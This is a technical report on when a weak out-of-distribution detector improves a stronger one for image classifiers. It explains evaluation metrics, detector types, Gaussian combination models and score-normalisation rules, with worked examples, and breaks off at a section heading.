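# Combining weak and complementary out-of-distribution detectors: when a weak detector adds value

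## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and when is one called weak?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input to a machine-learning model by how much it differs from the training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are OOD. Image classifiers need this check because they have no "none of these" option. A network with ten classes assigns one of the ten to every picture, and it may do so with high confidence even when the picture shows something else. Despite hundreds of papers on the problem, no published detector performs best in every setting, so researchers have begun combining several. Often one detector in the combination is much worse than the other, and it is not obvious that adding it should help.

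### From a score to a decision

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. A classifier trained on it turns each image into ten raw class scores, called logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that sum to one. If the classifier is given an image of an apple, none of its ten classes is correct, so a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) detector has to flag the image. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), the detector gives each image x a score S(x), flags x as OOD if S(x) is at or above a threshold λ, and otherwise keeps the classifier's answer. A post-hoc detector computes S from the trained classifier without retraining it.

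In this report, a higher score means "more likely OOD". Many papers use the opposite sign, and multiplying their scores by −1 converts them to this convention.

A simple choice of S is one minus the highest class probability. The invented scores below show how the two usual measures of quality work.

| ID image | Score | OOD image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 0.02 | bus | 0.08 |
| ship | 0.05 | wolf | 0.40 |
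| truck | 0.10 | apple | 0.55 |
| bird | 0.20 | mountain | 0.60 |
| cat | 0.45 | handwritten digit | 0.70 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. With five OOD and five ID images, there are 25 pairs. The bus outscores two ID images, the wolf outscores four, and the other three OOD images outscore all five. That makes 21 correct pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Published tables usually give AUROC as a percentage, so chance is 50.

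FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID images, all five have to pass, so the threshold sits just above the cat's 0.45. The detector then also accepts the bus and the wolf, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. A few ID images with unusually high scores can change FPR95 a lot. If the cat scored 0.65 instead, AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.76, while FPR95 would double to 80%. Real detectors can also differ much more in FPR95 than in AUROC. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports almost equal AUROCs on easy OOD images for a nearest-neighbour score and a gradient score on the same network, 90.30 and 90.25, but FPR95 values of 34.25 and 47.91.

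Papers also differ in which class they count as "positive". Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, set the threshold so that most ID data, for example 95%, pass. Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD inputs as the positives. Under that convention, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy set, the detector would have to catch the bus at 0.08, which would also flag the truck, the bird and the cat, giving an FPR95 of 60%. AUROC does not depend on the choice, which is one reason to prefer it when comparing sources.

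### What detectors measure

Detectors most commonly rely on the classifier's own confidence. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), used in the toy example, is one such score. The Energy score is another. It is computed from the logits as −log Σ exp(logit), and is high when no class receives a large logit. Both scores fail on OOD images that produce confident predictions.

Distance-based detectors use the penultimate features, the vector from which the last layer computes the logits. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to the training features of each class and measures the distance from the input's features to the nearest class mean, scaled by how much the features vary in each direction. The k-nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) assumes no particular distribution and measures the distance to the k-th closest stored training feature.

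Training features tend to vary mainly along a limited number of directions. When a large part of an input's feature vector lies outside those directions, the input has activated the network in a way that training images rarely did, which is separate evidence that it is out-of-distribution. ViM, the best-known detector that uses this evidence, adds an energy term to the size of that part.

GradNorm, which Huang and colleagues introduced, measures how strongly the network's last-layer weights would have to change to make its output uniform over all classes. It takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the softmax output, computes the gradient with respect to the last-layer weights W, and sums the absolute values. For features h, class probabilities p and C classes, the sum factorises:

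‖∂KL/∂W‖₁ = (1/C) · Σᵢ|hᵢ| · Σⱼ|1 − C·pⱼ|

The first sum is the size of the feature vector, and the second grows as the prediction becomes less uniform. Huang and colleagues expected both to be larger for ID inputs, so the OOD score is the negative of their product. GradNorm is thus itself a combination of two signals. On a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the product had an average AUROC of 86.31, compared with 74.65 for the feature factor alone and 81.66 for the output factor alone.

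Activation shaping edits the features before computing a confidence score from them. ASH sets all activations below a chosen percentile to zero, on the assumption that the small ones are mostly noise, and recomputes the logits from what remains.

### Kinds of shift

OOD inputs can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where the classes are new, or covariate shift, where the classes are known but their appearance has changed, such as from noise, blur or a new style. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD datasets have only semantic shift, while far-OOD datasets also differ obviously in appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of other objects are near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery are far-OOD.

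The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD is less clear on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues found the 1,000 classes in its standard version too diverse to say which new classes are semantically close, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors are therefore weaker on ImageNet near-OOD partly because Zhang and colleagues put the datasets that detectors did worse on in that group.

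Researchers disagree about whether covariate-shifted images should count as ID or OOD. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the method Generalized ODIN first brought them into OOD evaluation in 2020 and counted all of them as OOD. Later benchmarks count them as ID, and work on failure detection counts them as ID only when the classifier still labels them correctly. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues for ID because a model should generalise to changes in appearance, so a detector that rejects a blurry dog works against the purpose of the classifier. Zhang and colleagues adopt this view in their "full-spectrum" tests. The choice can change how a detector is judged, since a score that responds to blur gets a higher AUROC when blurred images count as OOD and a lower one when they count as ID. *ImageNet-OOD* reports that all the detectors it examined respond to image corruption.

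### Weak where, and on what

A detector is weak if its AUROC on the shift in question is close to 0.5, or far below that of the base detector, the stronger score it is added to. Whether a detector is weak depends on the model as well as the shift. Shin and Kim ran 18 post-hoc detectors on ImageNet classifiers of several designs, including ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which are transformers and process an image as a set of patches. Their AUROCs for four of the detectors, near-OOD first and far-OOD second, are as follows.

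| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 / 85.23 | 73.52 / 86.04 | 76.75 / 86.30 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 / 74.10 | 79.03 / 92.65 | 75.20 / 91.51 |
| ASH | 78.17 / 95.74 | 53.21 / 51.56 | 46.47 / 44.64 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 / 90.25 | 39.28 / 41.75 | 47.58 / 35.47 |

ASH is the best of the four detectors on ResNet-50 but close to useless on ViT-B/16. Mahalanobis trails ASH by more than 20 points in both columns on ResNet-50, yet it is the best of the four on ViT-B/16. Only MSP changes little between the two models.

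For ASH there is a plausible mechanism. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, note that ASH relies on sparse activations, with most values at or near zero, as in networks that use the common ReLU function. Layer normalisation in transformers spreads the activations evenly, so deleting the small ones removes useful information. Normalisation may also affect GradNorm's first factor, because it changes what the size of a feature vector means, but this is conjecture.

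A detector's performance also depends on the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues report near- and far-OOD AUROCs of 54.90 and 57.55 for GradNorm on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and 70.13 and 69.14 on the same architecture trained on CIFAR-100. Even with the same model and detector, results vary with the OOD images. In Shin and Kim's tables, Mahalanobis on ResNet-50 scores 89.80 against close-up textures and 48.51 against SSB-hard, a large set of unfamiliar ImageNet-style categories. The amount of reference data can also make a large difference. Yang and colleagues measured KNN on ViT-B/16 at 44.8 with about 1% of the training images as its reference set and at 77.8 with all of them, so the first figure alone doesn't justify calling KNN "weak on transformers".

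### Below one half

GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC of 41.75% on ViT-B/16 is worse than guessing. An AUROC well below 50% means that the score orders the inputs the wrong way round, with ID images tending to score higher than OOD images. Such a score still contains information, because reversing its sign turns an AUROC of A into 100% − A. GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC would then be 58.25% on ViT-B/16 and 64.53% on Swin-T. A score with no information would have an AUROC of 50% with either sign, but as the mathematics of combination will show, an AUROC of 50% does not prove that a score is worthless when combined with another.

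In Shin and Kim's data, the reversal on ViT-B/16 appears on all five OOD datasets, with values between 35 and 45. It may not hold more generally, because Yang and colleagues, using other ViT-B/16 weights and eight OOD datasets, found an average of 51.8, which is about chance. The two papers agree better on the Swin family, where Yang and colleagues report 39.3 for the larger Swin-B. They found 81.7 on ResNet-50, so both papers show a drop from convolutional networks to transformers, though its size differs.

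Covariate shift provides a more extreme example. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) counts corrupted images as OOD and reports a mean AUROC of 25.8 for a generative model's log-likelihood on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Reversing the score would raise the mean AUROC to 74.2.

Flipping a detector's sign helps only when its score is reversed. It corrects GradNorm on Swin-T but would take it from 90.25 to 9.75 on ResNet-50. Finding out which case applies normally requires examples of OOD data, which a deployed system may not have. Shin and Kim therefore keep the sign fixed for each method. Under that rule, a reversed score tends to pull a sum of scores in the wrong direction, while an uninformative one only adds noise.

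### What "hybrid" means

Fusion is any rule that turns several detector scores into one. A hybrid detector fuses two or more different kinds of evidence, such as a confidence score and a feature distance. Yang and colleagues instead reserve "hybrid" for methods such as ViM and GradNorm, which mix features and logits inside a single formula, and call the fusion of separate scores "score combination".

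Averaging classifiers' class probabilities is different from averaging their detector scores. Deep Ensembles, the standard version, train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the class probabilities. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of three different classifiers, two of which build on the image-and-text model CLIP, and then computes one confidence score from the average. If one classifier gives an image 90% cat and 10% dog, and another gives it 10% cat and 90% dog, the averaged probabilities are 50% each. With one minus the largest probability as the detector score, this average scores 0.5, which is fairly high and suggests the image may be out-of-distribution. Averaging the two classifiers' separate scores gives only 0.1, because each classifier is confident. Probability averaging therefore picks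 up disagreement about the class, which averaging these scores misses.

Deep hybrid models train one feature extractor jointly with a classifier and a density model, which estimates how probable a feature vector is. The paper that introduced them reported an AUROC of 100% on two benchmarks. Schlumbom and Frank (2025) rebuilt the method in *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, could not reach that figure, and concluded that it is impossible on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They argue that the classifier and density model interfere with each other during training and can collapse the feature space unless carefully balanced. Post-hoc fusion avoids this problem because the classifier is already trained.

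For a given model and a given shift, fusion succeeds only if adding the weak score improves on the best score already available. Comparing the combination with the weak detector, or with the average of the pair, sets the standard too low. Suppose a base detector has an AUROC of 0.90, a weak one has 0.55, and the sum of their scores has 0.85. The sum is well above both the weak detector and the average of 0.725, but it is worse than the base detector alone.

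## Can a score that is at chance alone improve a better one?

A score that is at chance alone can improve a better one if it separates OOD from ID inputs among those with the same base score. An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't rule this out, because it describes the score used alone to rank inputs from low to high, and a fused detector can use the score differently. Some chance-level scores separate these inputs well, and others not at all. A few help only when they have a negative weight in the sum, which is hard to justify without examples of OOD data.

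### The best rule looks at both scores jointly

Suppose every input has a base score s₁ and a weak score s₂. Let p_ID(s₁, s₂) and p_OOD(s₁, s₂) be the probability densities of each pair of values among ID and OOD inputs. The likelihood ratio divides the second by the first:

L(s₁, s₂) = p_OOD(s₁, s₂) / p_ID(s₁, s₂)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) establishes that no rule catches more OOD inputs than flagging those with the largest L, if both wrongly flag the same share of ID inputs. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, applied the lemma to screening for a disease with several blood markers. They showed that the probability of disease given all the markers has the highest possible ROC curve, with the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate. The same holds for the probability that an input is OOD, because it rises with L whatever the share of OOD inputs.

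The ratio splits into two factors:

L(s₁, s₂) = [p_OOD(s₁) / p_ID(s₁)] × [p_OOD(s₂ | s₁) / p_ID(s₂ | s₁)]

The first factor is the base score's entire contribution. The second compares how s₂ is distributed on OOD and ID inputs that share the same s₁, so it captures everything the weak score can add. If this factor equals 1 everywhere, s₂ adds nothing to this base detector, even if its own AUROC is good, but if the factor differs from 1, s₂ can add information even at an AUROC of 0.5. The best joint rule cannot do worse than the best rule on s₁ alone, because a joint rule can ignore s₂. When fusion lowers performance, the cause is therefore the fusion rule or how its weights were set.

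Using the lemma directly requires p_OOD, which a deployed system rarely has. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) frame OOD detection as a hypothesis test with data for only one hypothesis, and note that it is difficult to train a model to combine the scores without a representative set of outliers. Even with data from both sides, the ratio is sensitive to distributional assumptions that are often hard to defend (Liu, Liu and Halabi, *A min–max combination of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy*).

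### Measuring what is left after the base score

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns the same split into a sum. It is the average, over ID inputs, of the logarithm of p_ID/p_OOD, or roughly how much evidence one ID input gives that it is not OOD. Its chain rule reads:

KL(s₁, s₂) = KL(s₁) + average over ID values of s₁ of KL(s₂ | s₁)

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, use this identity to ask whether the sequence of a network's intermediate layers contains evidence that its final representation lacks. They replace s₁ with the final representation and s₂ with the earlier layers. The last term can never be negative, but they note that this does not prove the earlier layers help, because the term can be zero. This happens, for example, whenever each layer is invertible, since the final representation then determines all the earlier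 ones. An experimenter therefore still has to estimate the size of the term.

A post-hoc detector compresses thousands of feature values into one number, and two detectors can compress the same features differently. So even if the earlier layers add nothing to the complete final representation, a second score computed from that representation may still add to the first. A second score is certain to add nothing if it is a function of the first, such as its square or logarithm.

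### A model with two Gaussian scores

A simple model shows how large the gain can be and what sign the weight should have. Both scores are scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID inputs. On OOD inputs, their means are d₁ and d₂, and their standard deviations are still 1. The correlation between the scores is r within each group of inputs, and all distributions are Gaussian.

The AUROC of one score follows from its separation d. Take a random OOD score and subtract a random ID score. The difference is Gaussian with mean d and variance 2, so the chance that it is positive is

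AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A separation of 0 gives 0.5, and a separation of 1 gives 0.760.

To find the best combination, subtract from s₂ the part that s₁ predicts. Within each group, the best linear prediction of s₂ has slope r, so the remainder is e = s₂ − r·s₁. This remainder is uncorrelated with s₁, has variance 1 − r², and has an OOD mean of d₂ − r·d₁. For uncorrelated Gaussian scores the squared separations add up, which gives

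d²(best) = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²) = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂) / (1 − r²).

Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classification method, reaches this value. It is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights in the ratio (d₁ − r·d₂) to (d₂ − r·d₁). *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers* (Su and Liu, 1993) notes that Fisher's function gives the best linear combination at every false-alarm rate when the two groups are Gaussian and their covariance matrices are proportional. When the matrices are equal, as here, no non-linear rule can beat it either.

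In this example, the base score has a separation of 1 and the weak score has a separation of 0, which puts the weak score exactly at chance. The last row of this table uses a weight of −0.6, the best choice when r = 0.6.

| Fused score | AUROC if r = 0 | AUROC if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ alone | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| s₁ + 0.5·s₂ | 0.736 | 0.698 |
| s₁ − 0.6·s₂ | 0.728 | 0.812 |

If the chance-level score is uncorrelated with the base score, it only adds noise, so giving it any nonzero weight lowers the AUROC. If the correlation is 0.6, subtracting the chance-level score at its best weight raises the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.812 and lowers FPR95 from 74% to 65%. Adding it instead lowers the AUROC more than adding uncorrelated noise would. The base score alone has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats (natural-log units of evidence), and the chance-level score, which has none alone, increases this by 0.28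 nats when the two are combined.

The minus sign is there because s₁ and s₂ share noise. Among ID images, s₁ tends to be high when s₂ is high, because something unrelated to OOD status raises both. Being OOD raises s₁ but doesn't change s₂. A high s₁ is therefore stronger evidence that an image is OOD when s₂ is ordinary than when s₂ is also high, since in the second case the shared cause already explains the high s₁. Suppose a feature distance grows with a photograph's contrast, and contrast is the same on average for ID and OOD images. Contrast would have an AUROC of 0.5, yet subtracting the right multiple of it would make the distance more accurate.

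Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, describe the same effect in medicine, where sick patients correspond to OOD inputs and healthy ones to ID inputs. Suppose a measurable marker is the sum of an excellent marker that can't be measured directly and an irrelevant component. A doctor who measures the irrelevant component can subtract it to recover the excellent marker. Bansal and Pepe's possible example of such a marker is the change in a blood marker over time, which requires an earlier reading that may be uninformative by itself. Hamilton (1987), in *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant*, built an extreme regression example in which two variables are each almost uncorrelated with the outcome but together explain all of it.

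### When does a positive weight help?

Most fusion rules add scores, so the practical question is when addition pays. For the sum s₁ + b·s₂, the OOD mean is d₁ + b·d₂ and the variance is 1 + b² + 2br. The separation is

d(b) = (d₁ + b·d₂) / √(1 + b² + 2br).

The slope of this function at b = 0 is d₂ − r·d₁, so a small positive weight helps only if d₂ > r·d₁. When d₂ = r·d₁, the weak score is a noisy copy of the base score and its best weight is zero.

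A weaker partner can add more than a stronger one. If a base detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and each partner's correlation with it is 0.6, a partner with an AUROC of 0.779 is at the break-even point and adds nothing. A partner with an AUROC of 0.55 could raise the combined AUROC to 0.935, but only if its score is subtracted. Bansal and Pepe found the same U-shape, in which the best possible gain shrinks to zero and then grows again as the second marker improves from chance.

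A fixed weight b needs more than d₂ > r·d₁, because the second score brings its own noise. Setting d(b) > d₁ and solving for the ratio gives

d₂/d₁ > (√(1 + b² + 2br) − 1) / b.

The table lists this break-even ratio, and in brackets the AUROC that the weak detector must exceed if the base detector has 0.90.

| Weight b | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 (0.526) | 0.34 (0.670) | 0.63 (0.790) |
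| 0.3 | 0.15 (0.575) | 0.42 (0.706) | 0.68 (0.808) |
| 0.5 | 0.24 (0.619) | 0.49 (0.735) | 0.72 (0.822) |
| 1 | 0.41 (0.702) | 0.61 (0.784) | 0.79 (0.844) |

Under this model, an equal-weight sum improves on a 0.90 detector only if its partner has an AUROC above 0.70, even when the two scores are uncorrelated. A partner at 0.55 would lower the AUROC to 0.840. At its best weight of about 0.1, the same partner would raise the AUROC to 0.901, a gain too small to detect on most benchmarks. These weights apply to scores scaled to unit variance. On raw scores, the effective weight could take any value, depending on the scales of the scores.

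The gains are modest even when the second score is better than chance. Bansal and Pepe started with a marker that has an AUROC of 0.70 and detects 18.3% of cases when it wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, which in OOD terms is an FPR95 of 81.7%. Optimally combining it with an uncorrelated marker that has an AUROC of 0.60 raises the detection rate to 20.6%, and combining it with an uncorrelated marker as good as the first raises it to 27.6%.

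Averaging two equally good scores reduces their noise. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) illustrates this with two variables whose noise is independent. Their sum separates the classes √2 times as well as either one. With separations of 1 each, the AUROC rises from 0.760 to 0.841. A correlation of 0.6 would cut that to 0.785, and a correlation of −0.6 would raise it to 0.943. Less correlation is therefore always better for Gaussian scores of equal strength, but not in general. *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels* (Kontoyiannis and Lucena) shows that two correlated noisy observations of a signal are often more informative than two independent ones.

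One has to measure r within the ID inputs or within the OOD inputs, never on a mixture. Two good detectors both score OOD inputs higher, which by itself makes their scores correlated across a mixed test set. In Guyon and Elisseeff's example, the correlation is 0 within each class but 0.5 over both classes together. Someone who measured r only on the mixture might discard a useful second detector as redundant.

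### Why the minus sign is hard to use

ID data are enough to estimate r, but not d₁ or d₂, and the best sign for the weak score's weight depends on whether d₂ is above or below r·d₁. An engineer who subtracts the weak score is assuming that OOD inputs will not shift it much.

Subtracting the weak score can make detection much worse. If r is still 0.6 and the weight −0.6, but a new kind of OOD image raises both scores by one standard deviation, subtraction cancels much of the signal. The AUROC falls to 0.638, against 0.760 for the base score alone. The best rule for this shift is an equal-weight sum, with an AUROC of 0.785. The weight's best sign therefore depends on the shift, even for the same two detectors on the same network. One could estimate the sign from a few labelled OOD images, but the estimate would hold only for images of that kind.

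We can avoid choosing a sign by measuring how unusual the pair (s₁, s₂) is among ID pairs, in any direction. For two Gaussian scores, the natural measure is the Mahalanobis distance from the ID mean, applied here to the two scores instead of the network's features. Its AUROC is 1 − ½·exp(−d²(best)/4), which gives 0.662 in the example with d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0 and r = 0.6. The distance accounts correctly for the correlation but still does much worse than the base score alone, because it increases as much for an unusually low s₁ as for an unusually high one. In this example, knowing that OOD inputs score high on s₁ helps detection more than knowing r.

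Most practical methods therefore keep every weight positive. De la Jara and colleagues, for instance, remove the part of their second score that the first predicts, then add the remainder to the first with a weight of 0.3, fixed in advance. In the Gaussian model, the remainder has a negative separation whenever d₂ < r·d₁, so a positive weight can still have the wrong sign after the shared part is removed.

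### Informative scores with an AUROC near 0.5

In the Gaussian model, a chance-level score helps only when it is subtracted from the better one. Real scores are rarely that regular, and a score with an AUROC near 0.5 can be useful in at least three other ways.

A specialist detector recognises only one kind of OOD input. Suppose a detector scores 10% of OOD inputs above every ID input and orders the other 90% at random. Its AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The Mahalanobis detector on ResNet-50 is a less extreme real example. In Shin and Kim's tests, it did well on textures but was slightly below chance on SSB-hard.

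The value of a specialist depends on what the base detector already does with the same inputs. If the specialist raises the alarm only when its score exceeds every ID score, and the base detector handles everything else, then the gain in AUROC is

share of OOD inputs covered × (1 − base AUROC on those inputs).

If the base detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on every kind of input, adding the weak detector would raise the overall AUROC to 0.91. If the base detector has the same overall AUROC but is at chance on the 10% of out-of-distribution inputs that the weak detector catches, the combination would reach 0.95. If the base detector already has an AUROC of 0.99 on those inputs, the gain would be 0.001.

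Adding the scores wastes this. On the 90% of OOD inputs where the specialist is blind, an equal-weight sum mixes in pure noise and, under the Gaussian model, lowers a base AUROC of 0.90 to 0.818. Even if the sum ordered the remaining 10% perfectly, the total would be only 0.836. Bansal and Pepe analysed a case of this kind in which two markers each detect a different subtype of a disease. The best rule there ranks patients by

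p₁·exp(μ₁s₁ − μ₁²/2) + p₂·exp(μ₂s₂ − μ₂²/2),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with each subtype and μ₁ and μ₂ are the separations within them. Because exponentials grow so fast, the larger score dominates, and the rule behaves much like an "or". With two markers that each catch 18.3% of cases at 5% false alarms, and with each subtype making up 15% of patients, the best rule catches 29% and a linear one 24%. Bansal and Pepe also found that for a given overall performance, a sharp marker for a rare subtype is a somewhat better partner than a vague marker for a common one. Even so, they judged the gains in this model small, and tiny when the second marker is clearly the weaker.

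A score can also be at chance because it is unusually high for some OOD inputs and unusually low for others. Suppose ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. By symmetry, a random OOD score is above a random ID score half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5. But OOD inputs are much more likely to have extreme scores, so ranking by absolute value raises the AUROC to (2/π)·arctan 3 ≈ 0.795. This is better than the 0.760 of a one-sided score with a separation of 1. Brightness might behave like this if the OOD images included both very dark and very bright ones.

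Unlike the gain from subtraction, this gain needs no OOD labels, because the centre can be calculated from ID data alone. But it depends on an assumption about the shift. If the shift raises all OOD scores by one standard deviation, taking absolute values lowers the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.635. A practitioner therefore has to decide in advance whether to treat unusually low scores as suspicious.

In the third case, the two scores interact. Guyon and Elisseeff place four tight clusters of points at the corners of a square and assign them to two classes by the logical XOR function. In OOD terms, ID inputs have two low scores or two high ones, and OOD inputs have one of each. Each score alone has an AUROC of 0.5. If low scores are near 0 and high scores near 1, their sum is about 0 or 2 for ID inputs and about 1 for OOD inputs, so its AUROC is also 0.5. The absolute difference between the scores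 separates the groups almost perfectly. No weighted sum can do this, and tests that look at one score at a time can't show that the pair is useful.

Exact XOR patterns are unlikely in practice, but a milder form can improve a base detector that is already useful. Bansal and Pepe modelled two markers that are uncorrelated in healthy people but correlated in sick people, which could happen if both rise with disease severity. The best rule then includes the product s₁·s₂ and gives a higher combined score to inputs on which the two scores agree. When both markers have an AUROC of 0.70 and their correlation among the sick is 0.8, this rule catches 40.0% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 27.6% when the markers are uncorrelated in both groups. Adding a marker with an AUROC of 0.5 also brings a large gain if the correlation is strong enough, but a weighted sum of that marker and the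 base marker does worse than the base marker alone.

A density model fitted to ID score pairs would detect the first of these interactions but miss the second. In the XOR case, ID inputs leave two corners of the square empty, so the model would flag any input whose scores fall there. In the second case, the scores are correlated only among OOD inputs. Because the ID scores are uncorrelated, the model would treat agreeing and disagreeing pairs alike.

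Unlike all of these, pure noise has the same distribution on ID and OOD inputs at every value of the base score. A single AUROC cannot distinguish noise from the useful cases. A histogram of the score on both groups would reveal the two-sided score, and results broken down by OOD dataset would reveal many specialists, but an interaction shows up only when one looks at both scores together.

### Finding a useful partner

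If a detector's own AUROC is a poor guide to its value in a pair, one could test every pair instead. Bansal and Pepe compared the two approaches on simulated data with 110 markers, 250 cases and 250 controls. The usual strategy, pairing the ten best individual markers, produced AUROCs of up to 0.771. Searching all pairs found one with an AUROC of 0.944, which combined a good marker with a poor one that was highly correlated with it. Bansal and Pepe had built such pairs into the simulation, so the result shows that the usual strategy can miss them but doesn't show how common they are.

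On real data, the full search did worse than the restricted one. Bansal and Pepe drew 100 markers at a time from a study of 70 people with colon cancer and 70 without, chose pairs on half the people and tested them on the other half. The top pair from the full search beat the top pair from the restricted search in only 22 of 100 repetitions. One would expect this, because the full search had to choose among 4,950 pairs using data from 70 people, while the restricted search had only 45 pairs to choose from. After they enlarged the dataset to 7,000 by copying each person 50 times with a little noise, the full search won 89 times. That result is probably too favourable to the full search, since near-copies of the same person could appear in both halves. The same problem applies to OOD detection, where labelled examples from the relevant shift are even scarcer. An unpromising detector may improve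 a better one, but there may be too little data to identify it.

Correlation is not the only thing that upsets a ranking by individual quality. Cover (1974) constructed two tests, with results independent given the true class, such that the better test is best if one may run only one, and two independent runs of the worse test are best if one may run two. An invented pair of detectors shows how this can happen, with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs:

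- Detector A is right on 91% of ID inputs and on 91% of OOD inputs, so its error rate is 9%.
- Detector B never flags an ID input and catches 80% of OOD inputs, so its error rate is 10%.

Two independent detectors like A still have an error rate of 9%, because when they disagree there is no way to tell which is right. Combining one of each lowers the error rate to 5.4%. Two independent detectors like B have an error rate of 2%, because an alarm from either is always correct and both miss an OOD input only 4% of the time. Two detectors on the same network are unlikely to be independent, so real error rates would probably be higher. Still, the example shows that the kind of mistake a detector makes can matter more than how many it makes.

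### Why boosting does not settle the question

Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that if a learning method can always produce a classifier slightly better than chance, many such classifiers can be combined into one that is as accurate as desired. AdaBoost, the best-known algorithm based on this idea, trains a weak classifier, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, trains another classifier on the reweighted data, and repeats. It then combines the classifiers by weighted vote. If the classifier in round t has a weighted error of ½ − γₜ, where γₜ is its edge over chance, the error of the vote on the training data is at most exp(−2·Σγₜ²). With an edge of 0.05 in every round, this bound falls below 1% after about 920 rounds.

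The theorem does not guarantee that a collection of OOD detectors with AUROCs of 0.55 can be combined into a good one, for two reasons. The first is that boosting needs labels showing which examples are OOD to find the ones a classifier got wrong, and a post-hoc detector normally has only ID data. Synthetic outliers could supply labels, but the guarantee would then cover only those outliers and not the ones met after deployment.

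The other reason is that the edge over chance has to hold on every reweighting of the data. After the first round, the weight moves to the inputs that the base detector misjudges, and the next classifier has to beat chance there. AdaBoost meets this condition by training a new classifier each round. A fixed set of existing detectors may not meet it, because an AUROC of 0.55 on the original mixture does not imply any edge on the base detector's mistakes. A specialist would have that edge if its 10% of inputs were those the base detector misses, but not if they were inputs the base detector already gets right. With labels, boosting could also reverse the vote of any detector whose weighted error exceeded one half, and so use a partner that helps only when its score is subtracted, which an unlabelled sum of scores cannot do reliably.

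## How are scores combined, and what does each rule do with a weak member?

An engineer with several detectors and only ID data can combine them by putting the scores on one scale, merging them into a single number, and choosing a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate (the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged). The merging rule determines how much a weak member harms the result. Rules that add up evidence work best when the detectors agree, but a member that performs at chance adds noise to every decision. Rules that keep only the most extreme score suffer less from such a member and suit detectors that each specialize in different inputs, though every extra detector makes the threshold stricter for all the others.

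### Putting the scores on one scale

Raw scores have different units. A Mahalanobis distance can be in the hundreds, while one minus the highest class probability never exceeds 1, so their plain sum would be almost the same as the distance alone. Three conversions are common, and all need only a set of ID scores.

Standardisation subtracts the mean ID score and divides by the standard deviation, z = (s − mean)/sd. This gives each detector's ID scores the same centre and spread but, as Dadalto and colleagues point out, does not change skewness, heavy tails or multiple peaks. About 1 ID input in 740 has a z above 3 if the scores are Gaussian, compared with about 1 in 55 if they follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. The same z from two detectors can therefore represent very different amounts of evidence.

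Min-max scaling computes (s − min)/(max − min), so the lowest and highest ID scores alone set the scale. If one ID image scores ten times as high as any other and the minimum is 0, all the others fall in the bottom tenth of the scale. New inputs can also get scaled scores below 0 or above 1.

The third conversion replaces a score by its rank among ID scores. Given n calibration inputs, which are ID inputs held back from training, the p-value of an input x is

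p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs scoring at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

A low p-value suggests that x is OOD. If 9 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as x, then p = 10/1000 = 0.01. The p-values of new ID inputs are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, however the raw scores are distributed. But a p-value doesn't show how far a score is above the highest calibration score. With 999 calibration inputs, an image that scores just above the highest one and an image that scores a hundred times higher both get 0.001. The calibration inputs also have to be new to the detector. A KNN detector, for example, would measure a distance of zero between a stored training image and itself.

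None of these conversions changes how a single detector ranks its inputs, apart from ties, so they matter only when detectors are combined. When Dadalto and colleagues averaged 14 detectors on ResNet-50, the mean AUROC was 89.1 with min-max scaling and 89.3 with either standardisation or ranks. The choice of conversion mattered more when they kept only the most suspicious score for each input, which gave 87.9 with min-max scaling, 87.4 with standardisation and 88.5 with ranks.

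### The basic rules

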